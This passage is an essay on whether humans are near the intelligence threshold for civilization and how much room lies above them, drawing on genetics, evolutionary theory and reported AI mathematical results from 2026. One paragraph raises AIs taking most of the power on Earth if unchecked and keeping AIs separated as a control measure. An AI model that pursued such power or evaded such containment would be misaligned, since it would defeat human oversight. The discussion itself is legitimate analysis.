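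Henrich's account also places the most important change, from almost no cumulative culture to some, long before farming. Brains kept improving afterwards because better learners gained more from culture, so the first farmers may have been well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilization. They may also have been close to it, since a species that accumulated knowledge very slowly might never have started farming. The account doesn't establish how much of the later improvement was necessary.

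### Had intelligence stopped rising before farming?

The argument from timing works only if human intelligence was still rising when farming became possible. Suppose instead that it had reached an evolutionary equilibrium 300,000 years ago because biological constraints, such as the brain's energy use and the difficulty of birth, prevented further increases. Farming would then have begun whenever climate and culture allowed, and we could not infer from its date how much intelligence it required.

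The defender in the 2025 exchange thought this unlikely in principle, because it would be a strange coincidence if the drawbacks of intelligence balanced its benefits at exactly the level needed for a civilization. But there is a coincidence only if humans are just above that level, which is the point in dispute.

Brain size has not risen steadily over the last 300,000 years, contrary to the defender's claim that it did so throughout human evolution. Skulls of about that age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco held brains within the size range of people today. Some researchers think brains have shrunk since the glacial period, though others have reanalysed the skulls behind that claim and found no decline. Brain shape, however, did change. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues compared the insides of fossil skulls and found that the early brains were longer and lower, and that today's rounder form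 appeared only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The defender needs a change in that interval, after the warm period in which no civilization arose and before farming, but nobody knows whether rounder brains were more intelligent.

Ancient DNA gives a more direct view of recent change. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether the date when people lived predicted which genetic variants they carried, beyond what ancestry and migration would predict. They also calculated a polygenic score for each person by adding up the variants associated with higher intelligence test results today, weighted by the strength of each association.

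The average genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, plus or minus 0.12. Scores for years of schooling and household income rose too. Most of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. For schooling, Akbari and colleagues found the same trend using genetic associations measured in East Asia, which migrations within Europe could not have distorted. They also found weaker evidence in the same direction from a comparison using family studies, and no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume.

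If the score accounts for a tenth of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 in the score predicts a gain in intelligence of about 0.23 standard deviations, or 3.5 IQ points, rather than 0.74 standard deviations, or 11 points. Variants that the score misses could add to that gain or cancel it. Akbari and colleagues warn that nobody could have taken these tests in societies without writing, so selection must have acted on something else. Many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured healthier bodies, with any change in thinking a side effect.

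Even taken at face value, the rise can't show that intelligence was increasing before farming, because most of the period studied came afterwards. Farming changed what people ate, how they lived and which diseases they caught, and could have upset a long-standing equilibrium. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (2022) gives this reading some support, reporting that genetic scores related to cognitive function stagnated or fell slightly in Europe between the Early Upper Paleolithic, over 30,000 years ago, and the arrival of farming. The finding is weak because few people that old have left usable DNA. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* found that the score for general cognition rose in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, but the score for variants linked to language stayed flat. If language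 was the ability that mattered most, people may have had it in full long before they farmed.

All of this evidence comes from one part of the world. David Reich, the geneticist whose laboratory ran the 2026 study, told The Debrief that he doesn't know how similar the patterns will be in East Asia, East Africa or the Americas. He also said that ancient DNA can't show what happened one to two million years ago, which he considers the most important period of human evolution.

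An early equilibrium would not refute the threshold claim. If each hominid species settled at a level of intelligence slightly above the one before, the first species to pass the threshold would still have been only slightly above it. If the last step was large, as in the cascade Yudkowsky described, that species could have ended up far above the threshold. How far above would then depend on the size of the step rather than on how long people waited for a favorable climate.

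### Did humans just get there first?

Bostrom argued that humans hold their niche because they filled it first. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, describe how being first could be enough. They are responding to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that human-like intelligence depends on one or two steps so improbable that most planets never see them. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, and Carter saw no other good explanation for so long a wait. Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no improbable steps. Humans may have appeared when they did because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become fit for complex life and then for humans. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model.

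Mills and colleagues point out that a trait that evolved only once is not necessarily improbable, because the first species to have it may prevent others from following. Human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among human relatives before *Homo sapiens* drove the others to extinction. Researchers still argue about whether this happened to the Neanderthals. If it did, it weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments as well as Carter's. Yudkowsky took the lack of any close competitor as a sign that intelligence had not become harder to improve, but competitors would also be missing if humans had eliminated them.

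Humans could have been the first species to build a civilization even if they were well above the minimum intelligence required. If Neanderthals could also have founded one, at least two species were intelligent enough, and *Homo sapiens* may have been first because it was the one still alive when the climate improved.

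## The objection that there is little room above humans

Humans could have been barely intelligent enough to start a civilization and still be close to the most intelligent minds possible. Some people suspect this because of the demands that brains place on the body. Others argue that humans owe their success to language, which a species can acquire only once, that intelligence has a mathematical maximum, or that it isn't a single quantity a machine could have more of. Until recently, both sides had to argue mostly from evolution and theory. In late 2026, AI systems proved theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, which allows a more direct test.

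### What limits a brain

In the 1990s Yudkowsky proposed what he called Algernon's law: any simple, major improvement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The name comes from a Daniel Keyes story in which a mouse called Algernon has its intelligence raised by surgery and then loses it. If a single mutation could make people much cleverer without harming them, it would probably have spread long ago. So a gene or drug that easily raises intelligence probably has a drawback, such as greater hunger or worse health.

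*The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, describes several exceptions to the law. An enhancement's drawback may no longer matter, as with needing extra calories in a rich country. People may want something other than as many descendants as possible. Or evolution may never have been able to reach the better design, as in Yudkowsky's example of wheels.

Machines avoid most of the burden that a larger brain places on an animal. A human brain uses about 20 watts and the whole body about 100, so an ancestor whose brain used ten times as much energy would have needed nearly three times as much food. A computer that uses as much power as that larger brain, 200 watts, needs about $260 of electricity a year at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

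But machines can have bottlenecks too. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a meal that needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work. The first hot dog also takes one, and each further hot dog takes one more than the last. Nine meals therefore take 54 units. Even if buns took no work, 54 units wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Improving one part of a mind might likewise gain little if another part requires steadily more work. That could happen in a machine as easily as in a brain, though there is no obvious reason it should happen at the human level.

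Miles (2024) argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that any intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of about 100. In his account, animals stay at a fairly low level of intelligence because cleverer ones are better at cheating, which breaks up large groups. Humans escaped this limit through language and shared culture, which let groups grow from about a hundred relatives to hundreds of thousands of strangers. From then on culture held groups together, so natural selection stopped raising intelligence.

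Selection doesn't seem to have stopped, since Akbari and colleagues found genetic scores for test performance rising in Europe and the Near East long after farming began. Even if it had stopped, that wouldn't show how good a mind can be. Miles's argument is close to Bostrom's. Both imply that a species reaches the level of intelligence it needs for culture or civilization and has had little chance to go further. Bostrom infers that better brains are possible, while Miles infers that evolution will never produce them, and both could be right. Miles doesn't extend his limit to machines, and his worry about AI is that it may lack compassion.

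### Was language a one-time gain?

*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay, suggests that accumulated knowledge might explain why people have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. Suppose humans are only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, but are the only species with complex language. Each generation can then start from what the last one knew. If this explains the Moon landing, the landing need not be evidence that a modest change to a brain can bring an enormous gain in ability, which a further change might repeat. The future may then hold "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

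Yudkowsky considered this idea in 2013 and compared it to dividing up an investment portfolio's returns. If the portfolio gained 20%, the more of that gain came from stocks, the less came from bonds. Similarly, the more of human success we credit to language and large populations, the less we can credit to better brains. He then worked through a series of replies.

One reply is that the causes depend on each other. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Another reply is that humans may have only begun to benefit from communication. People pass on very little of what they know compared with thousands of Einsteins who could copy their skills into each other.

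The first small step in communication may matter far more than the rest. Yudkowsky's example fits a crude model in which a population's score is its size multiplied by the share of its knowledge that it passes on. A thousand individuals who pass on 1% score 10, beating a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand who pass on everything score only 1,000, while a hundred million who pass on 1% score a million. In this model, humans stay ahead only by outnumbering the AIs, and software is easy to copy. A hundred million AIs that passed on everything would score a hundred times as high as the humans.

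Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press led to such large gains if speech and writing had already delivered most of the benefit. This is a good reply to the idea that better communication had stopped producing benefits, but it provides little evidence about individual intelligence.

*How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that AIs could copy themselves and run faster, and that unchecked they would end up with most of the power on Earth. It argues that the source of their advantage still matters, because if each AI were only somewhat cleverer than a person, people could keep the AIs apart and get useful work from them more safely.

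### Is data the real limit?

*Limits to Learning*, another online essay, builds on Henrich's account of culture but goes further, putting the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". It argues that humans are mainly better imitators, and that data limits any mind. It illustrates this with a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. The essay acknowledges that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days, but argues that this was possible only because the program could produce unlimited data by playing against itself, which cannot be done for the real world.

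The claim about chimpanzees is hard to believe. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace led a project in which people raised a chimpanzee called Nim and taught him over a hundred signs. Terrace concluded that Nim never learned grammar. A child given similar lessons learns a language. If that is because human brains learn more from the same experience, most people would call it a difference in intelligence.

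The point about data is stronger, but people also miss a lot in the data they have. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* gave the example of ReLU, a simple rule for artificial neurons. A paper in *Nature* explained its advantages in 2000, but AI researchers ignored ReLU for about a decade, and by 2015 it was dominant. The essayist replied that any mind with limited computing power would miss things that look obvious in hindsight, because finding the simplest pattern in a large body of data is intractable. Perhaps the brain already makes nearly the best possible use of its computing power. If so, a machine could get further with more hardware, but not much further with better algorithms.

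### Can people understand anything?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any mind can understand. A machine might think faster and remember more, but no idea would be beyond people in principle. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a similar "General Intelligence Theorem", so its future has fast computers but no superintelligences. The idea resembles the result that any computer able to perform a certain basic set of operations can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

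Yudkowsky replies that an immortal person with endless paper could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. He adds that some people probably can't learn linear algebra at all. Deutsch could answer that they lacked interest or good teachers, which is hard to disprove. But even if Deutsch is right, universality puts no limit on how long understanding takes. If a machine finds an idea in a week and a person would need ten thousand years to grasp it, the idea is in practice out of human reach.

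There would also be little headroom in practice if human-level abstraction were enough for every useful technology. Yudkowsky finds it striking that people seem able to grasp all the future technologies they can imagine, though he doesn't consider this strong evidence. We would expect it even if some useful technologies were beyond human understanding, since people can't list technologies they can't imagine.

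### A scale with a maximum

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave each agent π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V* is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The score lies between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no computer can run it.

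Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, discusses what such a maximum would mean. In tic-tac-toe people have already reached it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but nobody can carry it out. Human players are far below it. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600. By the standard rating formula, he would score under 2% of the points against them. (The comparison is rough, because people and programs mostly play in separate pools.)

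A bounded scale can also make large differences look small. Hutter points out that replacing each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000 without changing the agents or their order. He thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but notes that in competition a tiny advantage may decide who survives.

Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum but can't rule it out, partly because behaviour that looks irrational sometimes makes sense once one knows the goal. The formula does little to settle the question. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that scores depend heavily on the programming language used to measure *K*, and that a suitable choice of language can put even a simple program close to the top.

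### If intelligence is many things

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) rejects the single scale on which Yudkowsky placed mice, people and machines. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence because they are good at different things. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns. Kelly thinks each of these abilities has a limit, since every physical quantity seems to have one, and asks why humans couldn't already be at the limit. He expects AIs to be different from people rather than above them. He compares them to physical machines, which as a group can outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

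We can't tell where a quantity's limit is just from knowing that it is finite. Speed is finite, for example, and nerve signals travel far below the speed of light. If intelligence consists of many abilities, the room above humans differs from one ability to another, and for some there is none. One mind is clearly above another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. The headroom claim doesn't require this, because an AI that was far better than people at science and strategy would matter a great deal even if it were worse than squirrels at finding acorns.

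Kelly also argues that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones, because engineers must always make trade-offs. This is true for a fixed amount of computing power, but a mind with more of it can improve at many things at once, and could beat a specialist that has less.

### The AI results of late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles similar to colouring a map, in which the colour of one country determines the colour its neighbour should have. If some colouring satisfies every rule, a computer can find one quickly. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is extremely hard to tell puzzles where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from puzzles where none satisfies more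 than 1%. It follows that for many practical problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate answers is just as hard.

Human mathematicians weren't far behind OpenAI's proof. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related problems for seven years. Some months earlier, he and two doctoral students had proved a weaker result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. When they heard rumours of the proof, they rushed out a 95-page paper in three days.

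The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth formula. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who argues that AI can't just have solved whichever famous problem was easy, because people had named this one in advance as a warning sign.

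So human mathematicians were not near the ceiling for proving theorems. People may also have misjudged where some ceilings are. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October results, includes a way to multiply *n*-digit numbers in fewer than about *n* log *n* steps, a count that many experts had believed to be the minimum since 1971. This is a reason to distrust guesses that the brain's algorithms are close to optimal, though it doesn't show how good they are.

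### Better thinking, or more speed and memory?

Speed and memory clearly helped with the Riemann proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the proof is longer than all the Lean code humans have written. At a hundred lines a day, one person would need over 460 years to write it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people, if any, know all of that work.

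The models also seem to have produced new ideas. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, says he steered the work towards a promising analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested steps that amazed him. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. The models may have found these ideas by trying a huge number and keeping the few that worked, but people search like this too, and Hutter notes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

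The Riemann proof is also partly a human achievement, since Alpöge guided Claude for months. Most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of *Quanta Magazine*'s reporting, so they are better evidence of what a machine can do alone.

One test of Deutsch's view that people can understand anything is whether they eventually understand these proofs. Almost nobody understood OpenAI's proofs when they came out, and Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years. If mathematicians succeed, Deutsch may be right, and the machines' advantage would lie in finding proofs. If a proof still makes no sense to anyone after decades of work, his view will look much weaker.

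### Tasks that nobody can check by computer

AI's lead is much smaller outside mathematics, and people are still ahead on many tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, such as animation and architecture, with people judging whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is a very fast improvement but still means the model fell short on most projects. The index can't measure headroom directly, because a perfect score would only mean that an AI had matched professionals.

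*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A model can practise on an unlimited number of proofs because Lean can check them, but no program can reliably predict whether a client will like an animation. This fits the argument of *Limits to Learning*, except that Go now looks less like a special case. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which he fears includes making better AI.

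The proofs are strong evidence against the suggestion that humans might be at the limit of every ability, and against Kelly's claim that general minds can't beat specialists, since Claude is a general-purpose model. They don't bear on Miles's limit for evolved brains. The milder form of the idea that language was a one-time gain remains plausible, because "AI geniuses, but not AI gods" fairly describes machines that outdo the best mathematicians but still lose to freelancers on most projects.
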